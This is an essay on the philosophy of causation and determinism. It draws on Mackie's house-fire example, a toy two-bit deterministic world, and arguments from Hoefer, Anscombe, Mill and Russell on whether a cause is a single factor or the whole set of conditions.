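# Determinism and Causation: Is the Cause One Factor or the Whole Set of Conditions?

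## Conditions, causes and the question at issue

Causation is the relation between causes and their effects, such as a drought and the famine it brings. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, permits only one future. Saying that something caused an event may differ from saying that the event was bound to happen, though people treat the two as equivalent in everyday talk. An ordinary causal claim usually picks out one factor among many and leaves the rest of the world unmentioned.

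In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) imagined a house fire that is put out before it destroys the building. Experts investigate and conclude that an electrical short circuit at a certain place caused it. They know that the short circuit would have burned nothing without flammable material nearby and the absence of an efficient automatic sprinkler at just the right spot. They also know that the house could have caught fire in other ways, such as through a short circuit somewhere else or an overturned oil stove. None of this makes them doubt their conclusion, nor should it, but it makes it harder to explain what they mean by "caused".

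### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Philosophers usually start by distinguishing necessary from sufficient conditions. A necessary condition is one without which the outcome does not occur, as water and oxygen are for human life. A sufficient condition guarantees the outcome, and it may be a single factor or a combination of several. The short circuit seems to be neither. It was not necessary for a fire in this house, since an oil stove could have started one, and it was not sufficient, since it could have occurred without a fire.

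The table below lists every combination of three of the factors in Mackie's story, on the assumption that nothing else in the house is about to start a fire.

| Short circuit occurs | Flammable material nearby | Sprinkler absent | House catches fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
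| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | No |

The short circuit occurs in four of the eight rows, and the house burns in only one of them. The same is true of the flammable material and the missing sprinkler, so none of the three guarantees the fire on its own. Only the full combination in the first row does, and it also requires conditions that the table leaves out, such as oxygen in the air. Mackie acknowledged that there were "no doubt quite a number of others".

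The table can mislead about necessity because it leaves out the oil stove. Changing any "Yes" in the first row to "No" removes the fire, so all three factors look necessary. But with a column for the stove, the house would burn in some rows without a short circuit. The short circuit was therefore necessary only in the circumstances, because nobody had knocked over a stove that day and nothing else was about to set the house alight. It was also sufficient in the circumstances, because the flammable material was there and the sprinkler was not. Mackie thought that people who say "A caused P" are often claiming roughly this about A, though he noted exceptions. However, the flammable material passes the same test, since it was also necessary and sufficient given the short circuit and the missing sprinkler.

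These terms also do not by themselves indicate which thing depends on which. Logic textbooks commonly treat "if p, then q" as making p sufficient for q and q necessary for p. This works when the example is elephants and trunks, since if being an elephant guarantees having a trunk, then nothing without a trunk is an elephant. It works badly for "If you touch me, I'll scream", the linguist James McCawley's example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*. The textbook rule makes my screaming a necessary condition of your touching me, which gets the dependence backwards.

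The house fire raises the same problem. If the first row guarantees a fire, then by the textbook rule the fire is a necessary condition of that row. This is partly right, since anyone who finds the house unburned can infer that at least one of the three factors was missing. But the fire did nothing to bring about the short circuit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between a reason why something is so and a reason for thinking that it is so. The short circuit is part of the reason why the house burned, while the burned house is a reason for thinking that something like a short circuit occurred. Only the first kind of reason is causal, and a table of conditions does not show which is which. Mackie accepted this and treated the direction of causation as something an account based on conditions has to add.

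### Laws and counterfactuals

On the usual view, the first row guarantees a fire because laws of nature connect sparks, fuel and oxygen with burning. A law of nature is a general truth about how things behave that does not hold merely by accident. If everyone in a room happens to be sitting, for example, "everyone here is seated" is true only by accident, so it is not a law.

In other cases, laws and accidents are harder to tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares the statement that all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter with the same statement about uranium spheres. Both are presumably true. The first is an accident, because nothing in the nature of gold rules out a sphere of that size. The second is arguably a law, or at least follows from laws, because that much uranium would far exceed its critical mass and could never hold together. Philosophers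 disagree about what makes the difference. David Lewis held that laws are the generalisations in whichever summary of the world's facts best balances simplicity and strength. David Armstrong held that a law is a real relation of necessitation between properties.

As Mackie pointed out, a true generalisation about a single fire does not show that a short circuit was needed for it. Suppose that a house has caught fire only once, and that a short circuit occurred on that occasion. It follows that every fire in this house has come with a short circuit. This would be just as true if the short circuit had been harmless and an oil stove had caused the fire.

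The experts are committed to the stronger claim that the house would not have caught fire if the short circuit had not occurred. Philosophers call this a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. A well-known pair of sentences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) takes from Ernest Adams, shows how counterfactuals differ from ordinary "if" statements. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is plainly true, because somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false. The first sentence is about what actually happened, while the second is about what would have followed if the past had been different.

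Counterfactuals help distinguish events that depend on one another from events that merely happen together. Suzy throws a rock at a window, Billy ties his shoes at the same moment, and the window breaks. The window would not have broken if Suzy had not thrown the rock, but it would still have broken if Billy had not tied his shoes.

Counterfactuals also rely on unstated background facts. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true of a dry match in an ordinary room, but becomes false if we add "in a room without oxygen". The philosopher Nelson Goodman saw in 1947 that the list of facts behind such a sentence has no obvious end, and that it is hard to say which facts belong on it without circular reasoning. We cannot hold everything else fixed, since one of the other facts is that the match did not light. The counterfactual about the house also depends on unstated facts. When we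 imagine that the short circuit did not happen, we assume without being told that the sprinkler is still missing and the oil stove still upright. Mackie thought a counterfactual was a condensed argument, which general truths about nature and facts about the house would complete. A speaker can be entitled to assert the counterfactual without being able to write out the full argument.

### Singular and general causal claims

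The experts' verdict is about one short circuit and one fire. "Short circuits cause house fires" is a different kind of claim, and it could be true even if most short circuits burned nothing. A singular causal claim relates particular events on one occasion, and a general causal claim relates kinds of event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives a convenient pair: the drought caused the famine, and drowsy driving causes crashes. (It also uses the labels "token" and "type" causation for the same distinction.)

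General claims raise the same problem about conditions as the fire does. Eating sweets causes tooth decay, but some people have unusually resistant teeth, and teeth decay for other reasons too. Mackie also discussed the yellow fever virus, which is a slightly different case. Nobody gets yellow fever without the virus, so it is necessary, but it is not sufficient, because people who have recovered from the disease are immune and can receive the virus without falling ill.

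Examples suggest that singular causal claims are not simply instances of general ones. Michael Scriven described someone who reaches for a cigarette, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. The reaching caused the stain, yet reaching for cigarettes does not in general cause carpet stains. Conversely, Ellery Eells noted that drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one, so the general claim does not summarise any singular cases. Some philosophers, including Lewis, take general claims to be generalisations about singular ones. Hume and Mill started from the general connection, and Eells thought that neither kind was more basic. The dispute matters for determinism because laws of nature are general, while the questions we ask about a fire or a person's action are usually singular.

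### Two questions about causes

Reference works disagree about whether "everything is determined" means the same as "everything has a cause." A student reader, Lander University's *Free Will and Determinism*, defines determinism as the view that all events have a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* denies that determinism is this thesis, or any thesis about causation. Part of the disagreement is over how to use the word "determinism." Peter van Inwagen, in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, conceded that several quite different theses have at least as good a right to the name as the one he defined. But choosing a definition does not settle whether the claim that everything is determined follows from the claim that everything has a cause, or the reverse.

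The other question is whether, when an outcome needed many conditions, the cause is one of them or all of them together. The experts named one, but the table suggests that only the whole first row was enough. Ordinary usage is little help, because people use "cause" in both senses, and even careful investigators switch between them during a single inquiry. Mackie noticed that an inquirer typically begins by assuming that the fire has some cause, meaning a full condition that is both necessary and sufficient for it, and then reports that the cause was the short circuit, which is only part of that condition.

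The claim that everything has a cause means different things depending on what a cause is. If a cause is a whole set of conditions that guarantees its effect, the claim means that for every event there was something that guaranteed it, which at least sounds like determinism. If a cause is a single factor, such as a short circuit, the claim means only that every event had at least one such factor behind it, and such a factor guarantees nothing by itself. It is a mistake to argue from one reading to a conclusion that needs the other, and the shared word "cause" makes that mistake hard to see.

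### Three tasks that are easily confused

People who disagree about "the cause" of something are often answering different questions. One is what makes something a cause at all, rather than an event that merely happened nearby. Another is which cause to mention. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003), an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, treats these as separate problems, which it calls "connection" and "selection". A third question is who or what to blame.

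The everyday idea of a cause encourages the confusion because it combines several different ideas. Max Kistler's *Metaphysics of Causation* starts from a list of ten features commonly associated with causation. Two of them are that whether one event causes another does not depend on any observer, and that effects depend on their causes in a way that counterfactuals can express. But another is that agents are morally and legally responsible for what they cause. A person who hears that the short circuit caused the fire may take this as a description of what physically happened or as a suggestion about who is legally responsible.

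When someone lights a match by striking it, we mention the striking and leave out the oxygen, though the flame depends on both whether or not we mention them. Lewis called this kind of selection "invidious discrimination" among causes. Scientists from a planet without oxygen might well mention the oxygen instead.

In an example from Sarah McGrath, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abigail goes on holiday and her neighbour Byron promises to water her plant. He does not, and the plant dies. Another neighbour, Chris, does not water it either. The plant would have lived if either of them had watered it, so counterfactuals do not distinguish the two failures. Yet nearly everyone will say that Byron's failure caused the death and Chris's did not. One explanation is that both failures were causes, but it is natural to mention Byron's because he broke a promise. Some philosophers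 go further and build what is normal or expected into the account of causation itself, so that Chris's failure was never a cause. On either view, the promise also makes Byron the person to blame.

Blame requires more than a causal connection. A tenant who switches on a kettle, and so sets off a hidden fault in the wiring, starts a house fire without being to blame for it. A landlord who removed the sprinkler to save money, knowing that the wiring was bad, may deserve most of the blame, although removing the sprinkler did not start the fire.

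## Determinism and how it differs from causation

When experts trace a fire to a short circuit, they make a claim about one house, whereas determinism is a claim about the whole universe. Philosophers therefore usually define it by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways a universe could be throughout its history. Laws of nature are deterministic if any two worlds that obey them and agree completely at one time also agree at all later times.

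In 1986 the philosopher of physics John Earman gave a stronger definition, quoted in Keil's *Determinism* (2008), on which worlds that agree at any one time agree at all times, including earlier ones. In *Strong Determinism*, Chen (2022) calls a theory "futuristically" deterministic if one complete state fixes everything later, and "historically" deterministic if that state fixes everything earlier. None of these definitions mentions causes.

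### A world made of two bits

A very small world shows what the definitions require. It consists of two bits, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and time passes in steps. At each step, its one law turns the state (x, y) into (y, x XOR y), where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The new x is therefore a copy of the old y, and the new y shows whether the old x and y differed.

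Suppose the state at time 0 is (1, 0). The new x is the old y, which is 0, and the new y is 1 because the old x and y differ, so the state at time 1 is (0, 1). The same rule gives (1, 1) at time 2 and (1, 0) again at time 3.

We can also work backwards. If the state is now (0, 1), the old y must have been 0, because the new x copied it. The old x must have been 1, because the new y is 1 only when the two old bits differ. So the state one step earlier was (1, 0). In general, the state before (a, b) was (a XOR b, a). If the state at time 0 is (1, 0), it was (1, 1) at time −1 and (0, 1) at time −2.

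There are four possible states at time 0, and the law permits one history for each.

| History | Time −2 | Time −1 | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| C | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| D | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

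No pair appears twice in any column, so two different histories never agree at any time. This world therefore meets Earman's definition, and anyone who knows one of its complete states can work out its whole past and future.

Knowing only part of a state lets us predict much less. If we know only that x is 1 at time 0, the history may be A or C, and x at time 1 may be 0 or 1. If we know only that y is 0 at time 0, we can tell that x will be 0 at time 1, but not what y will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* has a more realistic example. Mary notices a bright blue star, Sirius, and decides to stay outside a little longer. The starlight entered the solar system only a day or so before, so the complete state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix her decision. To fix it, a state at that time would have to cover a sphere at least one light-month in radius.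 To fix the entire future, it would have to cover all of space.

Other laws would fix the future without fixing the past. Suppose the two-bit world has a first moment and its law turns (x, y) into (y, y). The states (0, 1) and (1, 1) then both lead to (1, 1), so two worlds can differ at first and agree at every later moment. A law that fixed the new x but left the new y open would not be deterministic in either direction.

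### What determinism leaves open

The law of the two-bit world fixes the rest of a history once we supply a state, but it does not select one of the four histories. Chen uses "strong determinism" for the much bolder view that the laws of nature permit exactly one world. The two-bit world would be strongly deterministic if a second law required the state at time 0 to be (1, 0).

Determinism also differs from fatalism, the idea that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. In the two-bit world, a different state at time 0 would have led to a different state at time 3.

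Determinism also doesn't imply that anyone can predict the future. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace combined the two ideas in 1814, when he imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object, and was uncertain of nothing. Keil recommends separating them, because prediction is about what someone can know. A deterministic world of two bits would have a fixed future even though nobody inside it could calculate anything. Many systems in our own world are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in their starting states grow into large ones, so a small measurement error can ruin a forecast even if the laws are deterministic.

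The definition doesn't always settle whether two states "agree". It is obvious in the two-bit world, but Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall (2025), in *Deterministic Theories*, ask whether a world with one particle on the left and an identical one on the right agrees with a world in which the two have swapped places. If two worlds are exactly alike until now and then differ only by such a swap, determinism fails if the swapped states count as disagreeing.

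Halvorson and colleagues also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Gordon Belot about two theories with the same equations. In ordinary electromagnetism, physicists treat certain mathematically different solutions as descriptions of one physical situation, which makes the theory deterministic. Belot invented a theory about point particles called "blips", in which those solutions describe different situations, so one starting state has several possible futures. He concluded that determinism depends on how we interpret a theory. Halvorson and colleagues reply that Belot had described two theories, with a mathematical difference in which solutions count as the same. They prefer to apply the word "deterministic" to precisely stated theories rather than to the world.

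There must also be a limit on what can count as a law. If any formula could be a law, however complicated, every world would be deterministic, because some formula would fit its history exactly. Chen therefore thinks determinism is a significant claim only because we expect the laws of nature to be simple.

### Why determination is not causation

Carl Hoefer (2004) argues in *Causality and Determinism* that determinism has little or nothing to do with causation. He recalls that he felt obliged to point this out in the opening paragraph of his Stanford Encyclopedia entry on determinism, which the editors had already titled "Causal Determinism". Laplace, by contrast, called the present state of the universe the effect of its previous state and the cause of the next one. If the laws are deterministic, any complete earlier state guarantees every later one. It is natural to call such a guarantee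 a cause, but Hoefer gives several reasons not to.

One difference is that determination runs in both directions. In the deterministic theories physicists have, later states fix earlier ones just as earlier states fix later ones. In the two-bit world, the state at time 3 fixes the state at time 0. If fixing a state were the same as causing it, the state of the world a billion years from now would be a cause of everything we do today. We could avoid this by stipulating that causes come before their effects, but then the direction would come from our stipulation, not from determinism.

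Determination is also a logical relation, because a complete state and the laws together entail the later state. It would be contradictory to accept the first two and deny the third. Philosophers have traditionally thought of causation as a connection in the world, not a logical one. But entailment and causation might go together, which makes this reason for distinguishing them less decisive. Donald Davidson argued in a 1967 paper, reprinted in Sosa and Tooley's *Causation* (1993), that whenever one event causes another, some law covers the two under suitable descriptions, even if nobody knows the law. He also held that causation relates the events themselves, however we describe them. Entailment relates statements, so even on his view the two relations are different.

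Determinism and causation also differ over long stretches of time. If determinism is true, the state of the world a billion years ago fixes today's events just as fully as yesterday's state does, but it contains nothing we would ordinarily call a cause of them. Someone investigating a house fire would not go back that far, but they might examine what condition the wiring was in the day before.

Hoefer's last contrast is that ordinary causes are robust to small changes, while complete states are not. If his phone call at 4:00 a.m. woke his sister, we suppose that a call one second later would have woken her too, as would a call made with a housefly on the wall beside him. But if we added a housefly to the state of the world a billion years ago, or moved one event by a second, the world today might be different beyond recognition. On Earman's definition, any change to a complete state makes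 some difference at every other time, because two lawful worlds that differ at one time differ at all times.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same contrast with Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when a football game starts on television. The game and his thirst are the sort of things we call causes, but they don't guarantee that he gets the beer, since the phone might ring with tragic news or an asteroid might hit the house. The state of the world in 1900, together with deterministic laws, does guarantee it, but only by guaranteeing the entire physical state of the world at that moment. Nobody would mention the state of the world in 1900 to explain why Ted got up.

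Making determination stronger does not bring it closer to causation. If strong determinism were true, every actual event would occur in every world that obeys the laws. Any claim about what would have happened without one of these events, under the same laws, would then be vacuously true, because there would be no such case to consider. Chen points out that theories defining causation by these counterfactuals would make every event a cause of every other.

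Hoefer goes further and argues that a deterministic world as complicated as ours has no room for "genuine" causation, partly because unusual microscopic details could stop any everyday set of supposedly sufficient conditions from producing its effect. By "genuine" causation he means something stronger than a fairly reliable regularity that people can use for their own purposes. He agrees that such regularities could exist in a deterministic world. His contrasts show that when one complete state of the world fixes another, the first does not cause the second in the ordinary sense. But a short circuit could still cause a fire in a deterministic world, so the contrasts do not establish his stronger conclusion.

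### Whether the world is deterministic

Physics has not settled whether determinism is true. Even Newton's mechanics, which inspired Laplace, is not deterministic in every case. It sets no limit on speed, so an object could arrive from infinitely far away with no earlier sign that it existed. John Norton described a frictionless dome on which a ball resting at the top can begin to slide at any moment and in any direction, apparently without breaking Newton's laws, though some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system. Quantum mechanics is indeterministic on its orthodox interpretation, but Bohmian mechanics, a rival version, is a deterministic theory of particles. Determinism is difficult even to define in general relativity, and on the usual definitions it fails in many of the universes that the theory allows.

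A deterministic theory would not settle the matter unless it described the whole universe in every detail. As Keil observes, anything a theory leaves out could interfere with what it describes.

If causes had to guarantee their effects, anyone who accepted orthodox quantum mechanics would have to doubt whether a lump of uranium ever causes a detector to click.

### Causes that do not guarantee their effects

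In *Causality and Determination*, her 1971 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, Elizabeth Anscombe rejected the idea that causes necessitate their effects. Philosophers had long assumed that if an effect occurs in one case but not in another that seems just like it, the two must differ in some relevant way. Hobbes thought that once the entire cause was present, nobody could conceive of the effect failing to occur. Hume disagreed, since we can easily imagine a kettle that sits on a hot fire and stays cold. But he still took each cause to be an instance of a generalisation without exceptions, so in Anscombe's view he left the link between causation and necessity stronger than before.

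Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can know that one thing caused another without knowing whether it had to, or whether any exceptionless generalisation covers the case.
2. When we call it the cause, therefore, we do not mean that it guaranteed the effect.
3. What we mean is that the effect came from it.
4. The fact that one thing came from another does not imply that it had to, or that things of that kind always come from such sources.
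5. In some cases the cause was present and the effect could still have failed to occur, even though nothing prevented it.
6. An event can therefore have a cause without anything having guaranteed that it would happen.

We are often much better at working back from an effect to its cause than at predicting an effect from a cause. Suppose someone has a single contact with a person who has a contagious disease. A doctor asked beforehand whether the contact will pass on the disease can usually answer only "maybe". If the illness then appears, nobody hesitates to trace it to the contact.

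Anscombe called the common feature of all causes "derivativeness", meaning that effects come from their causes. A child, for example, comes from its parents whether or not they were bound to have one. She thought an account based on necessity misses this because a law may let us infer an effect from its cause, or a cause from its effect, without showing which is the source. Her complaint resembles Hoefer's point about the two directions of determination.

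She also doubted that the exceptionless generalisations existed. "Always, given an A, a B follows" is usually false unless we exclude every circumstance in which A would fail to produce B, and nobody can list them all. A substance has a temperature at which it catches fire, but a sample that reaches this temperature may still not burn. If it does not, we can say that something must have stopped it.

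Even that is too strong for her most famous example, which she took from the physicist Richard Feynman. Someone connects a bomb to a Geiger counter so that the bomb will explode if the counter shows a certain reading, and places the counter near radioactive material. The material may or may not emit particles that produce the reading. If the bomb explodes, we know what caused it, but it might not have exploded, even without any interference. Anscombe called this a non-necessitating cause, one that can fail to have its effect even if nothing prevents it. Her example of a necessitating cause, which fails only if something prevents it, was rabies, which kills anyone who has it and gets no treatment.

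### The appeal to the full cause

An obvious objection to the contagion example is that the contact was only part of the cause. In *What does causality have to do with necessity?*, Steward (2022) points out that the contact may have been long and close, in an enclosed room, with someone who was 55 and unvaccinated. Like the short circuit, the contact guaranteed nothing by itself, but defenders of necessity think the full set of conditions guaranteed the illness.

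Anscombe replied that the objection assumes there is such a set. Perhaps there is, but we can know what we mean by calling the contact the cause without settling that question. She also found the term "sufficient condition" misleading, because "sufficient" can just mean "enough". Whenever something has happened, enough must have been present for it to happen, but it does not follow that nothing else could have happened instead.

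Her reply shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the matter, as she conceded. Chemists worked successfully with valency, the combining power of atoms, before anyone could explain what it was. Similarly, people might recognise causes without realising that every cause, fully described, guarantees its effect. Steward accepts this concession. She also finds the idea of derivation less helpful than it first appears. A conclusion derives from its premises too, so we would have to specify that we mean causal derivation, which leaves causation unexplained.

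Anscombe therefore turned to cases that do not rely on our ignorance. In one, a machine throws balls into the space above a row of pipes, and one ball comes to rest in a particular pipe after many collisions. A slow-motion film would show how each impact changed its path. Yet nobody could have calculated in advance where it would land, because each collision multiplies any error in the measurements. The claim that the ball had only one possible path relies on Newton's mechanics, but the accuracy needed to pick out that path soon reaches the scale of particles, where Newton's mechanics no longer holds. As Anscombe put it, "a thing hasn't been caused until it has happened", whereas an outcome may already be determined beforehand. The film can therefore show what caused the ball to land where it did without giving any reason to think that it could have taken no other path.

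The bomb example answers the objection more directly. If radioactive emission is truly random, the explosion may not follow even when the full set of conditions includes the wiring, the counter and the exact state of the uranium.

### Critics of the bomb example

In *La necesidad en el concepto de la causación*, McMurtry adds to the example a disappointed scientist who wants to ruin an exhibition that includes a Geiger counter wired to a bomb. The scientist leaves some uranium beside the counter, and the bomb eventually explodes. The scientist could hardly plead innocence by saying that the uranium might not have set off the bomb, so McMurtry agrees that placing the uranium there was a cause of the explosion.

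McMurtry then compares this with leaving a hot stone beside a bomb wired to a thermostat. In both cases the culprit creates a situation in which the bomb will explode if the stone releases heat or the uranium releases particles. The stone is certain to release heat, while the uranium may not release the particles, but in both cases the explosion follows from the release by law. On this view, placing the uranium necessitated the explosion "conditionally", and the claim that it caused the explosion still implies a universal law, though a more complicated one than philosophers had supposed.

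This objection has force against the idea that causation has nothing to do with laws, but it weakens Anscombe's main conclusion much less, because McMurtry gives up the claim that every cause guarantees its effect. The objection also assumes that everything after the emission had to happen. An opponent could redesign the bomb so that several later stages also depend on random events, and the scientist would be no less a cause of the explosion.

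A determinist may also deny that the emission was random. If uranium emits the particles on one occasion and not on another, there may be some hidden difference between the two. McMurtry imagines a machine that measures the state of radioactive matter almost exactly and might or might not find such a difference. A stubborn determinist could maintain that the difference exists even if no instrument will ever find it. Bohmian mechanics, which is deterministic, remains a viable interpretation of quantum mechanics, so the bomb example cannot prove that some causes leave their effects open. But it still supports the claim that the word "cause" does not imply a guarantee. If the word did, we would have to wait for physicists to agree about quantum mechanics before we could decide whether the uranium had caused the explosion.

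### Causes as probability-raisers

Since the 1970s, many philosophers have accepted that causes need not guarantee their effects. The simplest alternative is that a cause makes its effect more probable. On this view, C is a cause of E if P(E | C) > P(E | not-C), where P(E | C) is the probability of E given C and other causal factors are held fixed. If the chance of the fatal reading were 1 in 1,000 without the uranium and 1 in 2 with it, the uranium would count as a cause without coming close to guaranteeing the reading. Smoking causes cancer in the same way, although many smokers never develop it. Such theories are consistent with Anscombe's conclusion, but they do not capture her idea that an effect comes from its cause, as one of McMurtry's examples shows. Two equally good boxers are about to fight when someone replaces the fair judges with judges who favour one of them. This makes the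 favoured boxer more likely to win, but he then wins by a knockout in the first round, so the new judges did not cause his victory. If instead he hears about the new judges, becomes careless and gets knocked out, their appointment helped cause a defeat that it had made less likely. Steward takes such problems as a reason to amend the theory, not to abandon it. Hoefer notes that causes of this sort could exist even in a deterministic world if the probabilities are stable frequencies, such as the proportion of people who catch malaria in places where the swamps have been sprayed.

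### Where the assumption survives

Steward thinks that Anscombe's success was only partial, even though probabilistic theories are now common. These theories mostly deal with general claims, such as whether a fertiliser increases crop yields, or with whether some fact made an outcome more likely. Anscombe was writing about particular processes that produce a result, such as one person infecting another. Steward argues that philosophers still tend to assume that each stage of such a process must necessitate the next.

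Steward finds the assumption in debates about the mind, where some philosophers argue that every bodily movement has a "complete" physical cause, so thoughts and feelings have no causal role. They often use "complete cause" to mean a causally sufficient condition, and Anscombe asked why we should believe that every event has one. Steward also finds it in the free will debate, behind van Inwagen's argument that an undetermined decision would be no better than a coin toss.

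She thinks Anscombe's lecture shows that we have no good reason to believe that causation involves necessity. The regularities we observe nearly always have exceptions, so anyone who does believe it must find support elsewhere. But she does not think the lecture refutes determinism, or even proves that causes never have to necessitate their effects.

Steward suggests that ordinary language makes the assumption hard to give up. "Making something happen" can mean producing it or ensuring it, and the two are easily confused. A hopeless golfer who sinks a difficult putt has made the ball go into the hole, but he could not have ensured that it would. She speculates that our early experience of pushing objects, which seem bound to move when pushed, may encourage the same confusion.

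She also thinks the assumption contains some truth. Ethanol that reaches a certain temperature in ordinary air must ignite unless something stops it, because that is the nature of ethanol. Heating it is therefore a necessitating cause in Anscombe's sense. But suppose someone was ready to smother the vessel with a damp towel, and a passing fly distracted them. The heating still caused the fire, and nothing interfered with it. Yet if nothing determined the fly's path, the fire might never have started.

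## The total cause as the whole set of conditions

Those who answered Anscombe by appealing to the full cause were relying on an older idea, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill put in its classic form in *A System of Logic* (1843). Mill discussed a man who eats a particular dish and dies, and who would have lived if he had not eaten it. People would say that eating the dish caused his death. Eating that dish need not always lead to death, but Mill thought that some combination of circumstances always does: eating the dish, having a particular bodily constitution and state of health, and perhaps even a certain state of the atmosphere.

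The total cause is what Mill defined as the cause of anything, "the sum total of the conditions, positive and negative taken together". Mill held that this whole set was the "real Cause" and that we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them" while excluding the rest.

### Why Mill refused to single out a condition

Mill explained why the eating seems special. It was an event, while the man's constitution and health were states that had existed for some time. The eating completed the set of conditions and the death followed, so the eating looks more closely connected with the death than the other conditions do. Mill thought it was not, because the man would have survived if any one of the conditions had been missing.

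People do not consistently choose the latest event as the cause. When a stone thrown into water sinks to the bottom, we can say that it sinks because of the earth, because it is close enough for the earth's attraction to prevail, or because it is heavier than an equal volume of water. Each answer is acceptable in conversation, but Mill thought each was equally unscientific if offered as the entire cause. He also doubted the distinction between a thing that acts and a thing that is acted on. We say that prussic acid killed someone, but the acid kills only through the body's own organs and processes, which Mill considered just as active in the death as the poison.

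The negative conditions are the things that had to be absent. A full list would be very long, so Mill put them under one heading, the absence of counteracting causes. He did not think that absences produce anything. If an army is surprised because its sentinel left his post, his absence did not create the enemy or put the soldiers to sleep. Philosophers still disagree about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts David Armstrong, who denied that omissions are part of the "real driving force in nature", with Hugh Mellor, who thought that a climber's not falling could be a cause of his not dying. On either view, the total cause has to include absences, since a short circuit and flammable material do not guarantee a fire if there may be a sprinkler overhead. However, a counteracting cause is one that would cause the effect not to happen, so Mill's heading already uses the idea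 of a cause.

### Must a cause be enough for its effect?

Mill's examples suggest that the conditions are on a par, but this does not show that only the whole set is a cause. We could just as well conclude that each condition is a cause, and that people mention whichever one interests them. To rule this out, we need a further argument:

1. A cause must be enough to guarantee its effect.
2. No single condition was enough to guarantee the man's death.
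3. Only the complete set of conditions was enough.
4. The complete set was therefore the cause of his death.

The second premise is hard to dispute. The third is less secure, because it holds only if some set of conditions was enough to guarantee the effect. Mill took this for granted, since he believed that every event follows invariably from some combination of earlier facts. But if radioactive emission is random, nothing guaranteed that Feynman's bomb would explode. The argument would then imply that the explosion had no cause, although the uranium plainly helped to cause it.

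In a deterministic world, the complete conditions a second before a death guarantee it, and so do the complete conditions a week before. Mill avoided having a separate total cause for every earlier moment by counting only the conditions immediately before the effect. For example, mixing sulphur, charcoal and nitre makes the mixture explosive. The explosiveness is a condition of any later explosion, but the mixing is only a condition of the explosiveness. By the same reasoning, a landlord's removal of a sprinkler last year is not part of the total cause of tonight's fire, though the lack of a sprinkler is. The rule therefore leaves out much of what an investigator would want to know.

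The first premise, that a cause must guarantee its effect, matters most. Mill's definition of a cause as what an effect invariably follows assumes this premise, so it cannot be evidence for it. A comparison gives the premise more support. If two people eat the same dish and only one dies, eating it cannot fully explain why one died and the other did not. Unless chance was involved, the two must have differed in some other way. But eating the dish may still have caused the death, and a doctor who traced the poison through the dead man's body would have good reason to say that it did. Anyone who agrees with Anscombe that a cause need not guarantee its effect can therefore accept Mill's observations about the dish and reject his conclusion that the cause is the whole set of conditions.

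### Russell's dilemma

Bertrand Russell also took philosophers to mean that a cause guarantees its effect, but he concluded in *On the Notion of Cause* (1912) that science has no use for such causes. He began by stating the supposed law of causality precisely: for every event e₁, there is an event e₂ and a length of time τ such that, whenever e₁ occurs, e₂ follows after τ.

The interval τ is needed because a cause and its effect cannot be next to each other in time. Between any two instants there is another, so no instant comes just before the effect. If the cause lasts for a while and changes, only its later part is next to the effect, and we can discard the earlier part as irrelevant. But what remains also has an earlier part, so we could repeat this forever. If the cause did not change, it would be strange for it to stay the same for some time and then suddenly produce its effect.

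If time passes between a cause and its effect, something can intervene. For example, an earthquake could wreck a ticket machine after someone puts in a penny but before the ticket comes out, so the penny alone is not enough to produce the ticket. We can add the absence of an earthquake and of other nearby interference to the cause, but each addition makes the same cause less likely to occur again. To rule out all interference, the cause would have to include the whole environment, and Russell thought the probability of repeating such a cause was "almost nil".

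Russell thought that science moves steadily towards larger sets of conditions. That unsupported bodies fall is roughly true, but physicists want to know how fast. This depends on a body's shape, the density of the air and, even in a vacuum, latitude and altitude. In theory it also depends on the positions of the sun and moon. By the time a physicist can calculate the result fairly exactly, the circumstances are so detailed that they are very unlikely to occur again. Russell said that the law of causality survives, like the monarchy, "only because it is erroneously supposed to do no harm". He accepted that there are dependable regularities, such as heavy, fast-moving stones breaking thin panes of glass, but denied that advanced sciences look for them.

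The lack of repetition is awkward for Mill because he relied on invariable succession. If a total cause occurs only once, its effect has followed it every time, but so has everything else that happened next. Mill also required the succession to be unconditional. Night has always come before day but does not cause it, because there would be daylight whenever the sun was above the horizon, even if night had not come first. This claim concerns circumstances that may never arise, so past repetitions alone cannot establish it.

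Laws of nature can support such claims. The law of the two-bit world gives the next state for each of the four possible states, including any that never occur. Kutach adds in *The Physical Foundations of Causation* that physical laws determine how much the effects will differ when two causes are only approximately alike. A set of conditions can therefore guarantee an outcome even if the set never recurs. This half of the dilemma shows only that nobody could discover a total cause by watching it happen repeatedly, not that total causes are impossible.

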